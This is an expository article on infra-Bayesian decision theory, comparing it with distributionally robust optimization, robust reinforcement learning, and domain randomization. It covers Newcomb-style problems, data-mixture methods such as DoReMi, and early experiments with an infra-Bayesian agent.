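Two of the sums start with a plain zero because their heads branches vanish when the agent contradicts the prediction. The worst case for both policies is a correct prediction, so the agent plans to pay. It keeps to this plan after seeing heads because the infra-Bayesian update stores the value of the tails branch. An agent that applied Bayes' rule and ignored that branch would refuse to pay.

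The same construction handles *XOR blackmail*, which reverses the ranking of the two main philosophical theories on Newcomb's problem. A house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites and can predict the owner sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay. An owner who would pay gets the letter 99 percent of the time and loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000, all from termites, for an owner who would refuse.

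Evidential decision theory, which picks the action that would be the best news, recommends paying the blackmailer, because payment is evidence that the house has no termites. It recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem for a similar reason. Causal decision theory correctly recommends refusing to pay, but it also recommends two-boxing. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay and one-boxes, because it compares whole policies on the assumption that each is predicted correctly.

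### Does a learning agent find the right policy?

The new formulation makes the mathematics tidier, but the designer still decides what counts as a contradiction. Kosoy's other reply is that the proper test of a decision theory is whether an agent that has to learn the rules of the game converges on the best reward when it plays repeatedly. Philosophers usually test a theory on an agent that already knows the rules, in whatever form suits the theory. A classical reinforcement learner passes Kosoy's test in the simple version of Newcomb's problem but fails in counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail. After receiving the blackmailer's letter, for example, it finds that paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so it learns to pay.

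An infra-Bayesian agent with low regret converges on the best policy in these games if its hypotheses include the right law. The designer supplies only a class of possible laws, so the agent has to learn from experience that one of them describes a predictor.

Convergence alone is a weak test, though, because an agent could pass it by trying every complete policy and keeping the one that earns the most reward. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values directly to policies converge to the best one they consider. Kosoy accepts that such trial and error would succeed eventually, but wants an agent that learns much faster by exploiting regularities in the environment. At the time of the reply, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the hidden-state laws that these games require. The robust bandit algorithms learn efficiently from set-valued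 hypotheses, but only in simpler settings.

### Pseudocausality and the transparent box

The method can fail if nothing ever tests a wrong prediction. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the second one if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box *when it sees the box full*. The best policy is to one-box when the box is full, which earns $1,000,000. In the table, the agent takes both boxes if the second one is empty.

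| Plan for a full box | Omega predicts one-boxing and fills the box | Omega predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes, the agent sees an empty box and never gets a chance to prove Omega wrong. Nature can therefore choose this false prediction without contradiction. Both plans then have the same worst case, so an agent can have low regret under the law while two-boxing and expecting an empty box forever.

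If Omega instead decides by predicting what the agent does upon seeing an *empty* box, the method works. If Omega wrongly predicts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the agent immediately exposes the mistake by taking only the empty box. The agent's best policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. Omega then has to fill the box, and the agent collects $1,001,000.

The condition that separates these cases is *pseudocausality*. Let π* be an optimal policy for the game. Pseudocausality requires that

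if every history that π can produce is consistent with the actions of π*, then π is also optimal.

The transparent-box game violates this condition. An agent that always two-boxes produces only the history "empty box, take both" and earns $1,000. The same history is consistent with the policy that would one-box on a full box, which earns $1,000,000. Kosoy states the condition informally as a rule that the environment may not punish the agent for what it would do in situations with probability zero. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* states a theorem for repeated games that satisfy the condition. As the discount factor approaches 1, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee under the law approaches the lowest loss in the actual game, and policies that become optimal under the law also become optimal in the game.

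Adding a little noise restores pseudocausality. Suppose Omega fills the box with probability 0.01 even when it predicts two-boxing, and let the loss be 0 for $1,001,000, 0.001 for $1,000,000 and 0.999 for $1,000. In a single round, the two plans still tie, with a worst-case loss of 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.989. Over many rounds, each false prediction about a one-boxer has a 1 percent chance of ending in a contradiction, which sets the loss for that entire history to 0. This limits how many false predictions Nature can use to raise the loss. The one-boxer's worst average loss falls to about 0.37 over 100 rounds and 0.004 over 10,000, while the loss for an agent that always two-boxes stays at 0.989.

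This example also shows that the finite version of the trick works only if the test that could expose a false prediction is not too unlikely or too far in the future, because a contradiction earns only as much reward as the best ordinary outcome. With infinite reward, any chance of exposure is enough to keep nature from choosing a false prediction.

For a noiseless Omega, *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* offers two repairs. The first has the agent occasionally do the opposite of what it intends, while Omega predicts the intention and accounts for the random reversal when it fills the box. Any false prediction then has some chance of being exposed. The second assigns an infinitesimal probability to situations that look impossible, which is enough to make nature avoid them if they lead to Nirvana. Kosoy called both repairs "a little hacky" on AXRP.

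Kosoy leans towards accepting the failure instead, since every decision theory needs some notion of a fair problem: one can always invent an Omega that punishes a particular type of agent. Kosoy also argues that a learning agent must discard a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, so it can't be expected to follow that hypothesis's plan for that observation. The reader who had objected to the Nirvana trick wanted learning agents to solve such problems anyway. Kosoy suspects that this is impossible but has not proved it. Until someone does, pseudocausality is better understood as a limit of the method than as a test of which problems are fair.

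### Mainstream models of the same dependence

In distributionally robust optimization, a *decision-dependent ambiguity set* changes with the decision x:

min over x of max over P in 𝒫(x) of E_P[ ℓ(x, Z) ]

A shop could use this to choose a price when it has only a rough idea of demand at each price. If x is a complete policy and Z is the resulting history, the formula is the same as the maximin rule for a law, with losses in place of rewards. The formula can express Newcomb's problem directly if 𝒫(one-box) allows only a full box and 𝒫(two-box) allows only an empty one. It can also express the transparent-box game, because the designer writes down the set for each policy and no prediction needs testing. But the formula alone does not connect the sets for different policies, so an agent that follows one policy may learn nothing about the results of another. Environments that share their structure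 across policies allow such inferences.

In work on robust MDPs, *policy-conditioned uncertainty sets* can mean two things. In one sense, the set varies with the policy being evaluated, so it has the same form as an infra-Bayesian law. In the other, the set contains the models that reproduce certain averages from data gathered under a fixed reference policy. Such a set can link the uncertainty at distant states and be less conservative than rectangular sets. But it does not change with the policy the agent later adopts, so it cannot represent a predictor that responds to that policy.

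*Performative prediction* studies models that change the data they are meant to predict, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto other roads. Deploying a model θ produces a data distribution D(θ). The model is *performatively optimal* if no other model θ′ has a lower loss on D(θ′) than θ has on D(θ), and *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ). *Performative reinforcement learning* extends this to policies whose deployment changes the transition probabilities and rewards.

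A stable policy can be far from optimal, as Newcomb's problem shows. One-boxing is optimal, but an agent that retrains on data from full boxes will switch to two-boxing, which earns $1,001,000 when the box is full. Omega then leaves the box empty, and the agent keeps two-boxing. The usual guarantees that retraining converges assume that the data distribution D(θ) changes only gradually with the model θ, which is not true with a perfect predictor. The standard formulation also gives each model a single distribution, while an infra-Bayesian law can give it a set of distributions.

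### What ordinary learners do

Bell and colleagues analyse what happens when standard algorithms meet such environments. In their *Newcomblike decision processes*, transitions and rewards depend on the state, the action and the policy. Their version of Newcomb's problem puts 5 in the transparent box and lets Omega fill the opaque box with 10 with the same probability p with which the agent one-boxes. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p. The policy as a whole earns

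p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

which is highest if the agent always one-boxes. But at every value of p, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it never stops exploring, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is two-boxing. A learner that stops exploring can settle on one-boxing, because it may never find out that two-boxing would have paid more. Exploration therefore hurts this kind of learner in Newcomb's problem, although deliberate noise helps an infra-Bayesian agent in the transparent-box game.

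Some learners never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he expects to find the traveller. The best policy is a fair coin toss, which is also the only ratifiable policy. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for rare random trials, cannot settle on this policy. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, the best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In simulations, learners that chose actions with probabilities based on the actions' estimated values reliably found this mixture if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

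Newcomblike decision processes can express the transparent-box game, since the contents of the box may depend on what the policy does in another state. They can also react to the exact probabilities in a randomized policy. The original infra-Bayesian posts consider only deterministic policies, although the Newcomb agent that Aryal and colleagues simulated in 2026 could randomize. However, a Newcomblike decision process specifies exactly how the environment responds to each policy, and its policies depend only on the current state. An infra-Bayesian law could require that other drivers become more aggressive as the self-driving car becomes more timid, without specifying how much, and could let their behaviour depend on the whole history.

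*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows environments to depend on the agent's policy in more elaborate ways. Its environments can contain a copy of the agent and run it through hypothetical histories. One computes what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. Each is also a single, fully specified environment, so it provides no protection if the designer has misjudged how the world reacts.

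Mainstream models can therefore already describe outcomes that depend on a whole policy, and decision-dependent sets combine this with a worst case. Infra-Bayesianism is more distinctive in how it builds policy dependence from environments that react only to actions, by ruling out the histories in which a prediction fails. A predictor then becomes a partial hypothesis that the agent can weigh against others, update on evidence and, under pseudocausality, learn to exploit. Bell and colleagues' results show that this approach addresses a real weakness of standard learners. Its practical value depends on finding an algorithm that learns these hypotheses much faster than trying every policy.

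## What has been built and tested

Researchers have used the worst-case rule to train image classifiers, language models and simulated robots. The results have often been good, though simpler methods have sometimes done about as well. Infra-Bayesianism has a much shorter practical record. Aryal and colleagues published the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent in May 2026.

### Groups in the training data

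A classifier can be accurate on average and still fail on an uncommon kind of example. In one standard test, most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background and most pictures of landbirds have land. A neural network can score well by using only the background, but it will then misclassify waterbirds on land. *Group DRO* divides the training data into known groups and minimizes the highest loss among them. Its ambiguity set contains all mixtures of the groups. During training, the algorithm keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest current loss.

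In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that giving more weight to the group with the highest loss does not help a large network that can fit every training example. Once all the training losses are close to zero, no group has a high loss left to reduce. When they prevented a perfect fit, by using stronger regularization or stopping training early, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

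Idrissi and colleagues (2022, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*) later got similar results by training on equal numbers of examples from each group, or by giving examples in small groups more weight from the start. This much simpler method was faster and had fewer settings to tune. On such tasks, most of the benefit may therefore come from keeping large groups from dominating the training, which does not require an adversary.

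### Data mixtures for language models

The text that language models learn from comes from several domains, such as web pages, computer code and encyclopedias, and developers have to choose the proportions. DoReMi, a method from 2023, chooses them with group DRO. It uses two small models, a reference model and a proxy. While the proxy trains, DoReMi raises the weight of the domains where the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's loss by the most. If Lᵢ is the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) on domain i, the method solves

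min over the proxy of max over weights w of Σᵢ wᵢ [ Lᵢ(proxy) − Lᵢ(reference) ]

It then averages the weights over the whole training run and uses the result as the mixture for the full-sized model.

Subtracting the reference loss matters because some text is hard for any model to predict. Without it, the adversary would put most of the weight on the least predictable domain, even if more training on that domain would not help. DoReMi therefore guards against the largest excess over the reference loss rather than the largest loss, which makes it closer to minimax regret than to maximin.

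Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, compared DoReMi with several alternatives, including their own, ByDoRe. Each method used million-parameter models to choose weights for 17 domains of the Pile, a public dataset. For each resulting mixture, they then trained a billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 13 benchmarks. In a second test, they used only two unusual domains, code from GitHub and e-mails from Enron.

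| Mixture | Average score, 17 domains | Average score, two domains | Operations to find the 17 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 45.75 | 37.72 | none |
| Web text only | 47.83 | not applicable | none |
| DoReMi | 47.94 | 38.18 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| RegMix | 48.22 | 33.15 | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| ByDoRe | 48.50 | 38.35 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |

DoReMi beat human-chosen weights by about 2 points, but training only on web text did almost as well. RegMix, which predicts good mixtures from many small training runs, was slightly better than DoReMi on the full dataset. On the two unusual domains, RegMix did much worse than the human-chosen weights because the domains' relative importance changed with the amount of training data. DoReMi does not rely on such predictions and did better than RegMix there. However, DoReMi's weights swing widely during training, so it needs a lot of data before their average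 stabilizes.

*DomainPilot* (2026) estimates that DoReMi takes three times the total compute of ordinary training, which would be right if the reference model and the proxy were as large as the final model. In Yuan and colleagues' test, both were about a thousand times smaller than the final model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the final model took about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, and DoReMi's search added only about 0.2 percent to that.

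Other researchers have adjusted the weights while the main model trains. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) tests a new reweighting rule of this kind on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, but describes the experiment as preliminary. According to Yuan and colleagues, the developers of earlier models such as GPT-3 and Llama 2 set their mixtures mainly by human judgment.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

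Language models can learn to reason by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the average for that problem. Every problem usually gets the same weight and number of attempts.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried two alternatives at Tencent's AI laboratory. Both sort the problems into groups by how often the model has recently found a correct answer within eight attempts, and update the groups as the model improves. *Prompt-GDRO* gives more weight to groups with a high average loss, much as group DRO does. *Rollout-GDRO* keeps the weights equal but gives more attempts to groups whose training signal is noisier.

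Rollout-GDRO is based on a square-root rule. If a single attempt contributes variance v to the training signal, n attempts reduce it to about v/n. For a fixed total number of attempts, the average variance is lowest when n is proportional to √v. Suppose two equally common groups have variances of 1 and 9, and the budget averages four attempts per problem. The best split is two attempts per problem for the first group and six for the second, which gives an average variance of (1/2 + 9/6)/2 = 1. Four attempts for each would give (1/4 + 9/4)/2 = 1.25.

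Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of benchmark problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

All three methods averaged the same number of attempts per problem, so the gains did not come from more sampling. In a separate test on the MATH dataset, Prompt-GDRO also raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9 to 39.6 percent. A version of group DRO with fixed classes of problems reached 37.7 percent, but its weights became concentrated on about half as many groups.

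Neither method protects strictly against the worst case. The worst group by solution rate would be problems that the model never solves, and GRPO learns nothing from these because when every answer fails, none scores above the average. Prompt-GDRO's softer weights shifted towards problems at the edge of the model's ability. Rollout-GDRO did about as well without reweighting any group, which suggests that the gains come mostly from directing effort to informative problems. The main comparison was with uniform training only, so a simpler rule, such as skipping problems that the model already solves, might achieve much of the same improvement.

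### Adversaries and randomized simulators

In robotics, the main alternative to worst-case training is *domain randomization*. The designer chooses a range for each uncertain property of the simulator, such as friction or the robot's mass, and draws new values from these ranges for every training episode. The policy learns to do well on average over the draws. Suppose one controller scores 100 in nine of ten equally likely settings and 10 in the tenth, while another scores 70 in all of them. Domain randomization selects the first because it has the higher average, 91, while maximin selects the second because its worst score is higher.

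*Robust adversarial reinforcement learning* (RARL) instead trains a second agent to make the first one fail. In the original 2017 version, this adversary pushes on the robot, for example on the foot of a one-legged hopper. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) points out that the first agent's estimate of how good an action is ignores the simulator's current properties. The task therefore seems to change whenever the adversary changes, which makes learning unstable. The paper's method, M2TD3, includes these properties in the estimate, so it can search for the property values that give the agent's chosen action the lowest estimated value and improve the policy against them.

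In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain properties. For a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, these were the ground friction, the mass of the torso and the mass of a thigh. The torso's mass ranged from 0.1 to 7. They trained each method for five million steps with each of ten random seeds, then measured performance over a grid of fixed settings. They scaled the scores so that TD3, an ordinary algorithm trained only on the standard simulator, gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

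| Method | Trained against | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | the standard simulator | 0 | 0 |
| NR-MDP | an adversary that alters the robot's actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| RARL | an adversary that alters the simulator | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomization | random settings | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | the settings that look worst | 1 | 1 |

Domain randomization beat RARL on both average and worst-case scores, even though it does not optimize for the worst case. Only M2TD3 had a better worst-case score than domain randomization, and M2TD3's average score was clearly lower. On HalfCheetah, domain randomization did slightly better than M2TD3 even in the worst case. Scores varied so much between training runs that many of the differences are uncertain. For a humanoid robot learning to stand up, this variation was much larger than the gap between M2TD3 and domain randomization.

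RARL may have done poorly because its training differed from the test. Its adversary can change the robot's properties at every step, but a real robot's mass stays the same while it walks. The bets on a single urn had the same problem, since a rectangular set let nature swap the balls between draws. Zouitine and colleagues note that most real uncertainty is not rectangular, so training against an adversary that can change the setting at every step can produce a different policy from the best one for a fixed but unknown setting.

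*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) avoids the moving adversary by solving a series of ordinary RL problems, each with fixed properties. The results of its method, IWOCS, depend heavily on the robot. In tests with two uncertain properties per robot, IWOCS had a worst-case score of 32.7 on a hopper, compared with 5.3 for M2TD3 and 4.7 for domain randomization. On a four-legged robot, IWOCS scored 0.9, compared with 4.1 for M2TD3 and 1.6 for domain randomization.

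Some methods fall between averaging and maximin. *Fast and Robust* (2025) presents PDTS, which chooses the simulator settings to train on instead of drawing them uniformly. On a robot that pushes objects, PDTS reached ordinary training's best average return 2.4 times as fast. It also did better on the hardest settings.

### What robotics groups use

All of these scores come from simulations. For real robots, the published evidence favours domain randomization. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey with contributors from NVIDIA and several universities, lists it among the techniques behind recent successes in transferring policies from simulators to real machines. OpenAI also used domain randomization in 2019 to train a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. Such papers do not show what companies use in their current products.

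Successful transfer usually takes more than randomization. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend first making the simulator more accurate, for example by measuring the real robot's friction and delays, and then training a policy that can tolerate the remaining differences. In robust planning terms, the first step shrinks the ambiguity set. Some differences are hard to remove. For instance, simulated people usually follow simple scripts, so a policy may learn to exploit behaviour that real people do not show.

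*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports which kinds of variation help robots controlled by models that combine vision, language and action. Policies trained without randomization did poorly on the real robot. Varying the camera position and the height of the table helped more than varying the lighting, the background or the objects on the table. Varying all five at once worked best. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the same approach to language models that use tools, with noisy text, temporary errors and irrelevant tools instead of changes in friction or mass.

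In domain randomization, as with ambiguity sets, the designer has to choose the range. A narrow range may leave out the real robot. A wide range produces robust but inefficient behaviour on it, according to *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which instead lets the policy adapt safely after deployment. Domain randomization also averages over settings, so rare ones get little weight. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that this can be unacceptable when safety depends on rare settings and the designer cannot test them enough.

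### When there is no simulator to randomize

Domain randomization requires a simulator with adjustable properties. An agent with only a fixed dataset can't use it, but can put an ambiguity set around a model estimated from the data. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with a KL ball and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

The dual formula for KL balls reduces nature's choice to finding one number, λ, for each state and action. Cui and colleagues train a neural network to predict λ instead of solving for it each time. This reduced training time to less than 2 percent of what the exact calculation needed, with similar robustness. The formula also requires several possible next states for the same state and action, but a record contains only the one that occurred, so a second network learns to generate plausible alternatives.

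The researchers tested DR-SAC and the other methods by changing each simulated task after training. When they altered a lunar lander's engine power by 20 percent, DR-SAC earned an average reward of 240, while every other method earned less than 180. On HalfCheetah, they changed the damping of a joint by up to half. DR-SAC's reward stayed above 6,300, while SAC's fell below 5,950. The largest reported advantage was with engine power reduced by 30 percent, where DR-SAC earned 9.8 times SAC's reward, but that ratio is large mostly because SAC earned so little.

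| Task | SAC | DR-SAC | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Landing a spacecraft | 16 minutes | 36 minutes | 238 minutes |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 13 minutes | 32 minutes | 159 minutes |

Adding robustness roughly doubled the training time. RFQI, an earlier robust method, was much slower because it takes 1,000 optimization steps to find the worst case at each update, while DR-SAC takes 5. The radius of the uncertainty set still has to suit the task, as Satheesh and colleagues confirmed on a simulated hopper.

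### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

Aryal and colleagues built their agent for problems without states, in which it faces the same choice in every round. The agent's belief is a finite list of a-measures, each a scaled probability measure plus a constant. In principle, each measure covers entire histories, but when the choice is between independent levers, the program only needs to record how often the agent has pulled each lever and how often that lever gave a reward.

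The program can combine hypotheses in two ways. A *classical mixture* averages them with fixed weights, as a Bayesian would. A *Knightian mixture* keeps them separate and scores each policy under whichever hypothesis is worst for it. The program can also nest the two, for example by averaging within each of two groups of hypotheses and taking the worst case over the groups. Each round, the agent scores a list of candidate policies, draws an action from the best one, and updates its a-measures on the result.

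As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single a-measure containing the same prior that an ordinary Bayesian agent used. In four problems with two levers, both agents made the same choices when given the same random numbers.

### The interval bandit

In the first test of Knightian uncertainty, lever 1 pays one point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change in every round for unknown reasons, so past results can't be used to reliably predict the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 points per round, compared with 0.3 for lever 1.

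The Bayesian agents in this test were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some chose lever 1. If the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, an agent that chose lever 1 loses 0.5 points per round compared with the better lever. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3, which happens when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

This advantage depends on the choice of prior. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also choose lever 2. A robust MDP planner that knew the two intervals would do the same, because the problem is a robust MDP with one state.

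The infra-Bayesian agent never switches, even if lever 1 consistently yields more points. Its regret compared with the better lever can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Its maximin regret is zero, because it always collects at least the 0.4 points per round that the intervals guarantee. Whether the agent did well depends on whether lever 1's good results could be a trick or reflect a lasting pattern, and the agent has no hypothesis that describes such a pattern.

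### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The predictor is right with probability α. One-boxing then earns 10α on average, and two-boxing earns 1 + 10(1 − α), so one-boxing is better if α is above 0.55. In the simulations, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at this point and earned the best possible average reward at every level of accuracy. They report that the agent also found the best policies, some of which require randomizing, in Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

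In this test, the agent knows all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn. Any planner that compared whole policies with the same formula would make the same choice. The test confirms that the program can represent an environment that depends on the policy, but it does not cover the harder problem of learning from experience that a predictor exists.

### The trap bandit

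The third experiment does involve learning. One lever gives a point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In safe worlds, that is all the agent has to learn. In risky worlds, each pull of the 0.7 lever also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points.

The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which lever gives a reward more often, but plans for the worst case on whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign the risky world a prior probability. A "greedy" Bayesian agent always picks the lever with the highest expected reward. An agent using *Thompson sampling* draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true, which makes it explore more.

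| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
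| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The regret figures imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that the trapped lever had a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe per pull. A pull of that lever is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 points on average, which is 9.6 less than the 0.3 from the other lever. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in mostly risky worlds therefore matches a single pull of the trapped lever, made before the agent could tell the two apart. An agent that kept pulling it until a catastrophe occurred would suffer one in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, of runs, which is close to the result for the Bayesian agents that were wrongly confident of being safe.

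With the same numbers, a greedy Bayesian that gives the risky world a probability q expects 0.7 − 10q from the lever that gives a reward more often and 0.3 from the other, so it risks the trap only if q is below 0.04. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore has an advantage only over a Bayesian that is almost certain the world is safe. A Bayesian that started with even odds would have avoided the trap and behaved much like the infra-Bayesian agent.

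If the world is safe, the infra-Bayesian agent loses 0.4 points in almost every round, because it avoids the better lever and so never collects evidence that the lever is harmless. The Bayesian's median regret of 0.4 does not reflect its rare catastrophes, but at a rate of 0.015 these add only about 15 points of regret per run on average, which is still less than the infra-Bayesian agent's 39.6. If the medians are used as rough averages, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than the Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 once more than about 6 percent of worlds are risky. A designer who knew that frequency could use it as the prior, so the case for the worst-case rule is strongest when nobody can estimate the frequency and a catastrophe would be much worse than years of lost reward.

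### The missing comparison

Aryal and colleagues compared their agent only with Bayesian ones, so their experiments do not show whether infra-Bayesianism improves on robust reinforcement learning. It probably does not on these three problems. A maximin planner with the same intervals would choose the same lever in the interval bandit, and one that took the worst case over a safe model and a risky model would also avoid the trap. The experiments do not compare the infra-Bayesian update with other ways of updating a set of distributions, and in the interval bandit and Newcomb's problem, nothing the agent observes affects its later choices.

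A more informative test would need several steps and a hidden state, as in the repeated bets on one urn. A planner with rectangular sets would be too cautious there, and an agent that applied Bayes' rule to every distribution might abandon a good plan. The current program cannot run such a test because it handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues plan to extend it to decisions with several steps and say some of the follow-up work has begun.

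## Two arguments from independent development

The overlap between robust planning and infra-Bayesianism invites two opposite conclusions. The argument for vindication runs:

1. Robust planners and alignment researchers reached the same idea.
2. They did so independently.
3. Independent agreement on an idea is evidence that the idea is sound.
4. So infra-Bayesianism was on the right track.

The argument for redundancy runs:

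1. Practitioners already planned for the worst case over a set of models.
2. Nothing in use depends on what infra-Bayesianism added.
3. So infra-Bayesianism added nothing to practice.

Both conclusions could be true, since an idea can be sound but unnecessary. But both arguments rest on claims about who knew what and when, and some of these claims are weakly supported.

### Who drew on whom

The worst-case rule is much older than infra-Bayesianism. Wald drew on John von Neumann's theory of zero-sum games for his version, and researchers in several fields then developed the rule further.

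| Year | Work | What it contributed | Where it led |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Wald | the minimax rule for statistical decisions without a prior | Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms |
| 1958 | Scarf | the worst case over all demand distributions with a given mean and variance | distributionally robust optimization |
| 1973 | Satia and Lave | Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities | robust MDPs |
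| 1980 and 1991 | Levi; Walley | credal sets; a general theory of imprecise probability | infra-Bayesianism |
| 1989 | Gilboa and Schmeidler | axioms for maximin | DRO, robust MDPs and infra-Bayesianism |
| 2003 | Epstein and Schneider | rectangularity | Iyengar's robust MDPs |
| 2005 | Iyengar; Nilim and El Ghaoui | the modern robust Bellman equation | robust reinforcement learning |
| 2020 | Kosoy and Appel | laws and a-measures | robust bandits |

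The first infra-Bayesian posts appeared in August 2020, 62 years after Scarf's paper and 15 years after the modern form of robust MDPs. Practitioners clearly didn't need an alignment theory to start planning for the worst case.

Infra-Bayesianism came later, so it could have been influenced by the work on robust methods but not the reverse, and to some extent it was. Kosoy said on AXRP in 2022 that the theory brought in concepts previously used mostly by decision theorists and economists. Kosoy and Pathak credit Levi with the term "credal set" and Walley with the general theory of such sets, and they note that natural axioms on preferences imply the worst-case rule. Iyengar had also drawn on economists, so the two groups learned the rule partly from the same field.

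Infra-Bayesianism also grew out of Kosoy's earlier work on "incomplete models", which robust planning did not. These are hypotheses that predict some features of a sequence and leave the rest open. One paper from that work generalized logical induction, a method that uses a simulated market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel only meant to summarize Kosoy's scattered posts in a short article. The mathematics did not work, but Kosoy found a more general structure that did, and the two spent five months on it. The betting market behind their 2025 regret bounds also draws partly on logical induction.

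Infra-Bayesianism's motivating problem, learning without a true hypothesis, came from alignment research, while its central tool came from economics and statistics. Borrowing the tool is a respectable way to build a theory, but it means that infra-Bayesianism is not an independent discovery of the worst-case rule.

### What agreement is worth

Two research groups adopting the same decision rule is stronger evidence that the rule is sound if they chose it independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group adopts a sound rule with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.4. If two groups choose independently, both adopt a sound rule with probability 0.64 and an unsound one with probability 0.16. Someone who started with even odds that the rule is sound should be 80 percent confident in it after learning that both groups adopted it. If the second group always copies the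 first, its choice adds no evidence, and confidence should stay at the 67 percent justified by the first group's choice.

Real cases fall in between. If the second group copies with probability c and otherwise chooses for itself, the odds that the rule is sound are

0.8 × [ c + 0.8(1 − c) ] / ( 0.4 × [ c + 0.4(1 − c) ] )

With c = 0.5, the odds are about 2.6 to 1, a probability of about 72 percent. Nobody can measure c for infra-Bayesianism, but the credits in its own literature suggest that c is high.

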